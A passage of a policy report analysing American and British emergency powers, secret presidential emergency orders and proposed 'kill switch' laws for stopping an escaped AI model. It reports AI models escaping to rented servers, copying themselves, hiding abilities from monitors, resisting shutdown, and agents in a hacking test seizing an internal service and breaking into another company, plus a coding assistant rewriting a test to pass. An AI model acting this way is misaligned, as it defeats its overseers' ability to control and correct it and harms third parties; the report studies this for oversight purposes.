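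The most flexible of these is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions. To use it, the President must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The President can then block or prohibit the use or transfer of, and other transactions in, property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The President should consult Congress beforehand where possible and must report to it immediately afterwards. Serious violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, a much stronger deterrent than the one-year maximum under the Defense Production Act.

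This power could reach a foreign developer's model or servers that a foreign customer rents, but not an American model on American servers with no foreign party involved. The statute also exempts "information or informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A company could argue that the exemption covers model weights, and it is hard to predict whether a court would agree.

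One use of the act against software was fairly slow. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus products in the United States, but allowed updates until the end of September to give customers time to switch. The export-control order that led Anthropic to shut down two models in June 2026 worked faster.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close communications facilities or put them under government control, with compensation for the owners. He can use this power over radio stations after proclaiming any national emergency. For wire communications, which would include the fibre-optic cables serving a data center, he must first proclaim a war or a threat of war involving the United States. Congress added the wire power in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

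The statute does not define a threat of war, so a president might proclaim one if he believed a foreign state was behind an AI attack. If he were as unsure of the attacker as the participants in RAND's exercises were, blaming China would help him justify the proclamation legally, but he would have a strong practical reason not to, since he might need China's help. It is also unclear whether section 706 covers the servers inside a data center or only the lines that connect them.

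The clearest American power for fast action is section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015. It lets the Secretary of Energy issue orders to owners, operators and users of critical grid infrastructure, without notice or a hearing, once the President determines in writing that there is a grid security emergency. Such an emergency exists when a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack is harming the reliability of critical parts of the grid, or is about to. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it if the President makes a new determination. The President does not have to declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act.

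If AI agents attacked a utility's control systems, the Secretary could order the utility to disconnect them. The Secretary might also be able to order it to cut power to the data center from which the attack came. But every order must serve to protect or restore the grid's reliability, so Section 215A gives the Secretary no power to act against a model that is stealing money or copying itself without affecting the grid.

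### Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the British government make temporary law without asking Parliament first. The King makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. There are three conditions, which the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) calls the "triple lock":

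- An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
- The measures are necessary and urgent for preventing, controlling or mitigating some aspect or effect of it.
- The regulations are appropriate and proportionate.

An emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Damage to human welfare can include loss of life and disruption of energy supplies, communications or health services. An event qualifies if it "may cause" such harm, so ministers would not have to wait for an escaped model to hurt anyone. They would still need evidence that the threatened damage was serious.

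The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can, including requisitioning or destroying property and banning specified activities. Ministers could therefore order a data center's operator to shut it down, or send officials to do it. They cannot use the regulations to ban strikes, impose military service, amend the Human Rights Act or create an offence with a prison term of more than three months.

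The main safeguard is that the regulations expire quickly. Ministers must lay them before Parliament as soon as possible, and they lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval they end after 30 days, and ministers must start again if they want more time. Parliament can also amend or reject the regulations, and the Act requires it to be recalled if it is in recess.

No government has used Part 2, so nobody knows how long drafting the regulations would take. Governments have preferred laws for particular sectors, such as energy and water, partly because the people who must obey them already know them. The Cabinet Office tells planners at every level not to assume that Part 2 powers will be available, which limits its value for preparation. Parliament can also legislate quickly, and passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020 within a week of its introduction. If an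 emergency leaves enough time to pass a new Act, Part 2 would save only a few days.

The government is now reviewing the Act. It asked for views between 14 July and 4 October 2026 and promised to respond within 12 weeks, which would be by 27 December. One question is whether the triple lock is still appropriate. The COVID-19 inquiry recommended considering Part 2 as a stopgap in the early stages of a serious emergency, until Parliament passes a more specific law. That role would suit an AI emergency well. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan: 2026 Implementation Report* discusses AI mainly in relation to jobs, cyberattacks and deepfakes. Any change to the Act would require an act of Parliament.

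### A rogue model in a commercial data center

Suppose an American company's model has escaped and is running on rented servers in a commercial data center in Virginia. It opened the account with a stolen American identity. It is breaking into other companies' computers, but it has not touched the power grid, and there is no sign that a foreign state is involved. The government wants *isolation*, which means cutting the model off from networks, credentials or power while other systems keep running. The table applies each power to this case and, for comparison, Part 2 to a similar case in Britain.

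| What responders need | American emergency powers | Part 2 in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which servers run the model | Probably covered by the Defense Production Act's information power | Covered |
| Get outside experts and computers for the analysis | Covered by priority orders | Covered |
| Make the operator stop the servers | Doubtful. Allocation is arguable, and the economic powers need a foreign link | Covered |
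| Cut the data center's cables | Not covered without a war or threat of war | Covered |
| Cut its electricity | Not covered unless the grid is in danger | Covered |
| Take possession of the machines | Not covered since 1953 | Covered |
| Stop copies running abroad | Mostly not covered | Not covered |

In the United States, emergency powers help most with finding and analysing the model and least with stopping it. This often will not matter, because the operator can switch off its own servers without permission, and most operators would want a criminal intruder gone. It will matter if the operator doubts the evidence or would have to cut off thousands of paying customers to be sure of stopping the model.

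Ordinary criminal law fills some of the gap. A judge can issue a search warrant within hours, and in the winter of 2023–24 the FBI used court orders to remove malware linked to Chinese state hackers from hundreds of American routers. The model's break-ins would probably justify a warrant for the servers. But a warrant names particular places or devices, so agents might need a new one each time the model moved. A model that had escaped but not yet done anything resembling a crime would be harder to reach. Several bills before Congress would create a direct power to order a shutdown.

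Small changes in the facts would give the President more options. If the model had come from a Chinese developer, he could probably use the economic powers the same day. If the model began attacking utilities, the Secretary of Energy could act under section 215A. But an attack on the grid would suggest that the response window W was closing. On the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, several of the strongest American powers would become available only around level 4 or later, after the best time to act.

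## Secret emergency orders and Cold War continuity plans

Even when a statute covers an emergency, somebody has to write the order, check it against the law and clear it with the departments that will carry it out. During the Cold War the US government did this work in advance and kept draft orders ready for the president's signature. It also had bunkers, lists of successors and emergency agencies that existed only on paper. Britain had a similar plan, the War Book, which it began before the First World War. Britain has since released some of its old plans, but the American orders are still secret.

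### Planning for a few hours of warning

In the early 1950s, Soviet bombers would have needed several hours to reach Washington, so planners assumed senior officials would have time to leave. Civilian leaders could go to Mount Weather, a bunker in Virginia, and military commanders could go to Raven Rock in Pennsylvania. Around 1960, the government built a shelter for Congress beneath the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia.

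Planners also had to settle who would be in charge. The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 puts the Speaker of the House next in line after the vice president, followed by the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet. By custom, one cabinet member stays away from the president's annual address to Congress, so that an attack on the Capitol could not kill everyone on the list. In 1958 President Eisenhower wrote to ten men, several of them company executives, asking them to run emergency agencies after an attack. Frank Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS, was to run communications. The agencies would be created only in an emergency, so naming their heads in advance took almost no resources.

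While the Greenbrier shelter was under construction, long-range missiles cut the warning of an attack to roughly half an hour, which in effect shrank the response window W. The Greenbrier is about 250 miles from Washington by road, so Congress could have used it only if a political crisis had given earlier notice. A president could still sign a ready-made order in half an hour.

### Presidential Emergency Action Documents

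A *Presidential Emergency Action Document*, or PEAD, is a secret draft order or message prepared for a US president to sign in a crisis. The most detailed official description is in the Office of Legal Counsel's *FY 2018 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*. The office, which advises the president and federal agencies on the law, calls PEADs "pre-coordinated legal documents", which presumably means that the departments concerned have agreed on the text. Each is an executive order, a proclamation or a message to Congress, for use in an emergency that disrupts normal governmental or legislative processes. The collection as a whole is secret, but a document becomes unclassified once the president signs it.

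Eisenhower's administration wrote the first PEADs as part of its plans for nuclear war, and later administrations extended them to other emergencies, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that has studied them through records requests. The Office of Legal Counsel prepared its own series in 1989. The George W. Bush Library's *Binder* (2022), a list of papers the library is withholding, gives some idea of how that series works. The documents have codes such as A-201 and D-402, and each draft is typically two to four pages long and comes with a summary and a set of comments. A-201 contains a message to Congress and a joint resolution for Congress to pass, so at least some PEADs ask Congress to act instead of bypassing it.

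The FBI's file *Presidential Emergency Action Documents, Pre-Positioning Program* (2016) has 16 public pages. Its title suggests that the government also stored copies of the orders where officials might need them.

Officials under President George W. Bush reviewed the collection in 2004, 2006 and 2008 and added eight documents, bringing the total to 56. In fiscal year 2012 the Office of Legal Counsel began another update, including a legal review to make sure each document reflected current law and suited the emergency it was written for. The update was still under way when the office wrote its 2018 budget request.

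The most recent public count, again about 56, comes from the Office of Legal Counsel's budget papers for fiscal year 2022. The office's *FY 2025 Congressional Submission* (2024) does not mention PEADs, and neither does the summary of its 2027 request. The office may have finished the review, or it may have stopped describing the work in public. The current number of PEADs is not public.

No president is known to have used a secret emergency order. A 2026 commentary in The Washington Spectator says this is because no emergency has been dire enough to justify it. A president could hardly use one in secret, because the people who had to obey it would need to read it.

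### What the papers show and what researchers infer

No PEAD has leaked, and the government has never declassified one. Outsiders have learned about their contents from other documents that discuss them. Official reports from the 1960s indicate that PEADs of that time let the president detain "dangerous persons" inside the United States, censor the news, prevent international travel and suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. Other past drafts would have provided for martial law, declared a state of war, and issued a general warrant for searching and seizing people and property. One would have halted production of the Federal Register, where the government publishes its orders.

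Evidence about more recent PEADs comes mainly from the Bush-era reviews. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) draws on more than 500 pages that the Bush Library released. The library withheld another 6,000, so the public has seen about 8% of the material. The table separates what the released pages show from what the center and an outside expert concluded from them.

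| Subject | What the released papers show | What researchers infer |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | Officials examined at least one PEAD based on section 706 of the Communications Act and apparently added three more. One official called the section "very broad" | A president might claim a "kill switch" over much of the internet |
| Detention | In June 2008 the Office of Legal Counsel was still revising one document because of a recent Supreme Court opinion | The opinion was *Boumediene v. Bush*, on the right of Guantanamo prisoners to challenge their detention, so a PEAD suspending habeas corpus had survived |
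| Travel | Officials highlighted a 1978 law that allows limits on the use of passports | Restricting travel was still an option |
| Other emergency powers | Officials cited the national emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 in connection with at least one PEAD | Some PEADs put into effect other powers that a declared emergency makes available |
| Military action | The papers deal mostly with civilian agencies | Military plans exist at a higher level of secrecy, according to the PEAD expert William Arkin |

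The inference about detention is fairly strong, because the Supreme Court decided *Boumediene* in the same month. But outsiders don't know what the revised text said, and the lawyers may have narrowed the president's claim or dropped it. The memo shows that the office was updating at least one document to reflect court rulings.

The inference about the internet is weaker, because officials noticing that section 706 was broad does not show that they planned to shut down the internet. Raw Story's *Trump prepares 'Doomsday' option despite 'drooling incompetence'* (2026) reports that Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote in July 2026 that the contents of the PEADs "hint at" orders to flip an internet kill switch and commandeer social media. Taylor is a fierce critic of President Trump, and his list closely resembles what was already public, so it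 adds little independent evidence.

### What Congress knows

Congress knows that PEADs exist because the Justice Department described them in its budget requests, but it apparently does not know what they contain. The law requires presidents to report even the most sensitive covert operations to at least some members of Congress, but no such rule applies to PEADs. The Brennan Center found no evidence that any administration had shared one with the relevant committees, or that Bush's officials consulted Congress during their reviews.

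Members of both parties have tried to change this. The *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025*, which Rep. Steve Cohen introduced in June 2025, would give the president 15 days to submit every existing PEAD to the House and Senate committees on intelligence, the judiciary and government oversight, and 30 days after approval to submit new or revised ones. The bill also covers any similar document under another name. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, still listed the bill as in committee in September 2026.

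Two other bills from 2025, the Congressional Power of the Purse Act and Senate bill S. 2838, contain sections on disclosing PEADs to Congress. Republican Sen. Rand Paul's REPUBLIC Act also had such a section in the version he put before the Senate Homeland Security Committee in 2024. None of these proposals has become law, and any still pending will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

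Outsiders may also find it harder to learn about PEADs from old records. The Bush papers became available because the Presidential Records Act requires the White House to preserve its documents. The Clinton Library also has about 7,793 pages on PEADs and emergency powers, gathered for a 2018 records request. But the Trump administration has concluded that the Act is unconstitutional. On 20 May 2026 a federal judge ordered White House staff, including the National Security Council, to comply with it, DRG News (2026) reported. The government has appealed, according to American Oversight, one of the groups that sued. If the government wins, future researchers might find no record of a PEAD review carried out in 2026.

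### How much time drafting saves, and what secrecy costs

A PEAD mainly shortens the authorization step of the response time R. The Office of Legal Counsel says its review involves original legal research, checks on other agencies' legal work, and extensive writing and editing. By 2017, its roughly 26 lawyers, who had many other duties, had spent more than five years on about 56 documents. In a crisis, the same lawyers would write a single order in days or perhaps hours, but they would have less time to catch mistakes. Early drafting also forces departments to settle disagreements before the emergency.

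But a draft order creates no legal power. An order to switch off a commercial data center would depend on the statutes described above, which have gaps. If no statute applied, the president would have to claim the power directly from the Constitution, as some early PEADs did. A company could then refuse and go to court, and the delay might cancel out much of the time saved by drafting the order in advance.

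Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a draft is lawful. The Office of Legal Counsel reviews the 1989 series, which it also wrote. White House lawyers and National Security Council staff take part, but they too work for the president. No judge or outside lawyer can examine the text until the president has signed it, and by then people may already be in detention or networks may be offline.

Outsiders find it equally hard to know whether a draft is current. If a PEAD relied on the Defense Production Act's priority powers, for example, only the few people who could read it could have noticed that the document would have stopped working during the Act's 2025 lapse.

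How well an order works depends largely on the people who must obey it. Government departments may have agreed to the text of a PEAD, but there is no sign that private companies have seen any. A cloud company ordered to isolate thousands of servers would be reading the order for the first time, and its lawyers would have to interpret it while its engineers worked out whether they could comply. Some of the delay that the government avoided by drafting the order in advance would then occur at the company.

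There is still a serious case for secrecy. An enemy who knew where officials would go could attack them there, and the government gave up the Greenbrier shelter after *The Washington Post* revealed it in 1992. An enemy could also learn from draft orders which weaknesses worry the government most and what it would do first, then attack before the orders took effect or plan around them. Lawyers may also write more frankly if they expect their comments to stay private. The Bush Library cites both national security and the confidentiality of advice to the president as reasons for withholding its 1989 drafts.

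These reasons are convincing for keeping locations, communications and the timing of particular steps secret. They are much less convincing for the legal basis of an order, since statutes are already public and an enemy gains little from knowing which one a president would cite. They also do not justify keeping the documents from the intelligence committees, which already receive reports on covert operations. Showing them to a few dozen more people would raise the risk of a leak, but Congress accepts that risk for other secrets. A later section discusses the separate problem of keeping plans from an AI system that might read them.

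### The British War Book

Britain's War Book covered practical instructions as well as legal authority. *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* (Mason, 2026) describes how every government department had a manual with checklists, staffing rosters and step-by-step instructions for tasks such as evacuation and rationing. Planners had maintained War Books since 1911, and by 1939 they had prepared a "shadow" Ministry of Economic Warfare that could become a full ministry when war began.

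On 24 August 1939, ten days before Britain declared war, Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act in a single day. The Act let ministers issue regulations without a separate statute for each. By the end of the war they had issued 377, on subjects from the price of bacon in Northern Ireland to the death penalty for looting.

For the practical part, planners had assumed that people new to the War Book could pick it up and follow it. Ronald Wells, a Home Office official who had worked on the book since 1935, wrote that this assumption "proved to be fallacious". Ministers also had trouble managing the measures without knowing in detail how each one depended on the others. These problems arose despite decades of planning and the presence of officials who remembered the emergency laws of the First World War.

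Wells's experience is a warning about PEADs, because very few officials can have read them. The US government may have operating manuals for the orders, but their contents are not public. In January 2025, American Oversight's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2025) asked the Justice Department for a related document, a briefing book on federal legal powers for emergency response, also known as the Attorney General Emergency Manual. A briefing book can tell officials which powers exist, but they would still need practice to use them quickly.

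Britain stopped maintaining its War Book in 2004. On 10 April 2026 Sir Richard Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff, confirmed that the government was writing a new one. Ministers also plan a Defence Readiness Bill containing "powers in reserve", but they will not introduce it before 2027, and Mason expects it could then take years to become law. He argues that the limits on Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act make it inadequate for a major war.

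Mason would keep the new War Book secret but debate its principles in public. Officials would first draft the powers they expect to need and identify which ones the 2004 Act already allows. The government would put as many of the others as possible into the Defence Readiness Bill and the rest into a draft war-powers bill, which Parliament could examine as a crisis approached. If all of this failed, ministers would fall back on the royal prerogative, the powers the Crown can use without Parliament's approval.

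This is a better compromise than the American one. Parliament and the courts would know what kinds of order to expect without an enemy learning the operational details. Its weakness is that Parliament would need enough warning to debate the draft bill. Mason doubts that Britain would again get days of warning before a war, as it did in 1939, and an AI emergency might give even less notice.

### AI in continuity planning

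No public description of PEADs mentions an AI emergency. Mason's paper covers much more than the War Book, but it mentions AI only as a source of disinformation. The nearest precedent is in the Clinton Library's files on emergency powers, which cover "Y2K", the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Officials were therefore willing to consider emergency powers for a computer failure, though the files may not include a PEAD written for one.

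The US government may still have a secret plan, such as a draft order written to respond to a large cyberattack but also applicable to an escaped model. But the current and former officials in RAND's exercise on an AI-driven attack apparently knew of no such plan. A real president's advisers might know of one, but if they didn't, the plan would not shorten their discussion.

PEADs may also be used too late. They are for emergencies that disrupt normal government, and nuclear planners could expect an attack to make that disruption obvious. But an AI system could copy itself across hundreds of data centers while Congress and every federal agency worked normally. The government could write new PEADs for that stage, but it would then need to justify using extraordinary orders while Congress could still pass a law.

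Some of the physical preparations would carry over more easily to AI threats. An independent government network, for example, would address the worry about compromised communications in RAND's exercise. Lithuania has a separate encrypted network for about 500 core state institutions, designed to work independently of public telecommunications. Britain's government network connects more than 100,000 sites, but Britain has no hardened, physically separate system, and Mason recommends considering one for wartime. With one, British officials could still reach one another while disconnecting the public networks that an AI was using.

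## Proposed powers to order an AI system shut down

In the Virginia example above, American officials had good legal tools for investigating an escaped model, but it was doubtful that they could compel anyone to stop it. Several proposals from 2026 would let a government order a shutdown directly. The most detailed is a bill in the US House of Representatives. California's governor has published recommendations that are stricter in some respects. None of the American proposals had become law by early December 2026. The British government has rejected calls for a shutdown power.

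*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that refineries and chemical plants have standard emergency shutdown systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. A sensor can detect that the pressure in a tank is too high, but a legislature has to define in words when an AI system has become dangerous. Most of the difficulties below come from those definitions.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

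The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI system shut down. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026.

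The bill applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, valued at the market rate for cloud services, so a company could not avoid the law by owning its chips. But the bill does not set a date for measuring that rate. If cloud prices halved, the computing used to develop a $150 million model would be valued at only $75 million, and the bill might no longer cover the model even though it was just as dangerous as before.

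To be covered, a company must also run such a system and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. These conditions would exclude a laboratory that used its models only for its own research, a well-funded newcomer without revenue, and probably a company that only publishes its weights for download.

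The revenue condition, read literally, might exempt a large company's newest model, because that model earned nothing the year before its release. A regulator would more likely add up the revenue from all of the company's large models. The Secretary could settle the question, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

### What companies would have to be able to do

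Covered companies would need the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would have to issue this requirement as a rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law. That deadline is optimistic, given that the Commerce Department never finished the AI reporting rule it proposed in September 2024.

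The department would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These could greatly reduce the harm from a false activation. A hospital that could fall back on last year's model would be disrupted much less than one whose software stopped. In the press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors say the bill would establish this graduated framework, but the bill's text only requires the department to consider it.

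The bill does not require companies to test their shutdown controls or practise using them. The department would check a company's controls only after an order, to verify that the company had complied. The bill also excuses any violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This allowance is reasonable for faulty paperwork but poorly suited to emergency controls, because a company whose shutdown control failed in an emergency could argue that it owed no penalty as long as it repaired the control within a month.

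### When the government could issue an order

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
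- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include changing its own safety restrictions and getting access to its own weights, both without permission.

Only the second kind requires harm, so the words "has occurred" restrict the Secretary less than they first appear to. If a model had already disabled a monitor, the Secretary would not have to wait for deaths. A single case like that in ordinary use would probably be level 2 on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, when people can still reverse the situation.

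The same breadth makes false activation easier. A coding assistant that rewrites a test so that its own faulty program passes is pursuing a goal its user did not intend. Under a literal reading, this is a covered incident that the company must report. The main protection is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and shutting down a model over one rewritten test would clearly be disproportionate.

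The wording is an obstacle when officials have strong evidence of danger but nothing has happened yet. If researchers showed that a model on sale can guide a novice through making a pathogen, or the FBI learned that thieves had copied a model's weights, the Secretary would have to wait, because neither is a covered incident. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act and Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act both cover emergencies that are about to happen. The AI Kill Switch Act uses similar language elsewhere, in a provision that would let the Attorney General sue over a violation that "is about to occur". Extending that language to shutdown orders would take only a few words, but officials would then sometimes act on predictions that turned out to be wrong.

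This gap undermines one of the sponsors' arguments. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic, when the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" because two models were so good at hacking. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), a summary of an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, reports that Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone because it could not check at scale which users were foreign. Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that Congress should set proper standards if the government is going to switch such models on and off.

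But the ability to hack is not a covered incident. Unless Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had also misbehaved outside testing, the Secretary could not have used the AI Kill Switch Act against them, and the government would probably have turned to export law again. Under the bill's text, credible risk is relevant only to the graduated controls that the department must consider, although one of the bill's supporters, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes it as covering a deployed system that "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

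### Appeals and penalties

A company would have to carry out an order, preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the petition would not suspend the order. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill does not bar the court from suspending the order during its review.

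The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from its AI, or about $1.4 million a day. If it petitioned at the last moment and the Secretary took all five days, a mistaken shutdown would cost it about $9.6 million before it received an answer. Its customers might lose much more. The bill offers no compensation and, unlike section 707 of the Defense Production Act, does not expressly protect companies from customers' lawsuits, so even a company willing to comply might hesitate.

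A shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have no expiry date and would continue until the Secretary or a court ended it. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on each order, but with no deadline. By comparison, the Secretary of Energy's grid orders last up to 15 days, and British emergency regulations end after 30 days. A short, renewable time limit would let officials act just as quickly but require them to justify the shutdown again once they knew more.

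A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. For the smallest covered company, each day's fine would equal about 15 days of AI revenue. A company earning $36.5 billion a year from AI takes in $100 million a day, so it could pay the fine and still gain by running the model. The department would also have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing a fine. The Attorney General could ask a federal court to enforce the order, which is a stronger threat than the fine against a large company in a hurry.

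### Whether the bill would have reached the July incident

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill in light of OpenAI's admission that its models had gone out of control, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news story reposted by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. But the copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI told the public about the incident, so the drafters presumably did not have it in mind when they wrote the clause most relevant to it.

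That clause excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions. The exclusion makes sense because testers deliberately provoke models into misbehaving, and companies would have an incentive to test less if every discovery risked a shutdown order.

OpenAI's agents, however, were taking a test of hacking ability, and Semafor described their attack on Hugging Face as part of that evaluation. The exclusion would almost certainly have covered everything up to 8 July, including the 27 June alert and the agents' takeover of an internal service. The department could have argued that the agents were no longer in a controlled environment once they reached the public internet. OpenAI could have replied that only red-teaming needs a controlled environment, since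 the bill does not define "other structured testing".

A court might well have favoured the government, because a break-in at another company is hard to describe as a test. But arguing over the definition during an emergency could have delayed the response. The sponsors could fix this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system leaves its test environment or affects anyone outside the company.

The reporting deadline is also too long for a case like this one. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If the 15 days had started with the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, a day after its agents began compromising Hugging Face. If they had started on 5 July, when staff found the agents in control of the internal service, the report would have been due on 20 July, the day OpenAI worked out what had happened. Under a 48-hour deadline,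 the report would have been due on 29 June or 7 July, both before the break-in.

Even a 48-hour deadline starts only when the company realizes it has an incident, and in June OpenAI's responders did not think they had one. The Secretary could use subpoenas to investigate based on other information, without waiting for a report. Hugging Face, for example, had told law enforcement by 16 July, but its systems had already been compromised by then.

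The bill's technical requirement would have changed little, because OpenAI could already stop its own tests and lacked only the decision to do so. An early report could have helped if it had reached an outside official who was more alarmed by it than OpenAI's staff were.

The bill has a different gap in the case of the escaped model in Virginia. The Secretary would send an order to the company responsible for the model, but that company could shut down only its own service, not a copy on someone else's servers. The bill would cover the data center's owner only if the owner also ran and sold large AI systems, and even then it is unclear whether the owner would be the company "at issue". The bill is therefore most useful against a model that its developer still controls. A power to stop an escaped copy would have to apply to data centers and cloud companies as well.

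### California's recommendations

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to maintain the ability to shut down their models. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in 2026. According to a 2025 analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 dealt with shutdown only through disclosure and did not require developers to have that ability. According to another Assembly analysis, SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, but only 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The federal bill has no faster deadline for imminent threats.

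In September, after the July incident, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order asked for recommendations by 16 November on several subjects, including a "kill switch" whose effectiveness an independent organization would continually verify.

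On 18 November, Newsom's office summarized a state agency's recommendations, written with advice from four outside experts, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, require companies to prepare verified plans for containing their models, and allow the state to limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that companies would have to demonstrate that they can shut down large systems, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents.

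| | California law now (SB 53) | California's recommendations | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No shutdown power | An emergency in which a company refuses to contain its system | A covered incident has occurred |
| Who decides | The company | State officials | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials |
| Permitted action | None by the state | Immediate shutdown | Any proportionate action, up to full shutdown |
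| Deadline for reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 48 hours | 15 days |
| Review of an order | Not applicable | For legislation to settle | Petition within 48 hours, appeals court within 60 days |
| Tests and drills | No shutdown test | Companies demonstrate that they can shut systems down | None, but an audit after each order |

California's plan is better on testing because a demonstration can reveal a broken control before anyone needs it. The demonstration's value will depend on who watches it. Rif Saurous of the testing organization METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The recommendations suggest that the state could assign auditors itself. Setting this up will take time, since the state agency has until 1 May 2027 just to publish the criteria for approving independent verifiers.

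Reserving the order for companies that refuse to act should prevent some false activations, since the people who know a system best get the first chance to fix the problem. But the order would then be unavailable in a case like July's, when OpenAI tried to contain its agents and its repair was not enough. A California law should probably also cover a company that tries to contain its system and fails.

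A state power could still reach many leading developers, because 32 of the top 50 private AI companies are based in California, by the count in Newsom's order. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom has also asked Congress to adopt the framework as a minimum that states could exceed.

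### Other bills in Congress

In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his own shutdown bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent. The attempt failed, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Any single senator can block a unanimous consent request, so the failure is weak evidence of how a majority would vote. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) describes a dispute over the bill between Kennedy and Sen. Paul, who had earlier tried to make presidents show Congress their secret emergency orders.

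That week, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially no time left to act before the November elections. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected no movement on Kennedy's bill or on rival AI bills from Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley. The AI Kill Switch Act will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

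Two other proposals would have the government step in earlier. Both would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would cover dangerous models that have not yet done anything wrong, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not. It would help less with a model that escapes during development, and one of the two models in the July incident was an unreleased prototype.

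The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator at OpenAI might have heard about the June alert within days and reached a different conclusion from the on-call staff. Of all these ideas, this one would do the most to speed up detection and decision-making, the two steps that took so long in July. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

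### Britain and China

Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. The article's headline pairs the refusal with the argument that superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. A British order could stop a model running in a British data center, though it could not switch off servers in Virginia. A country can also gain time by isolating its own networks, even if it cannot stop the source of an attack.

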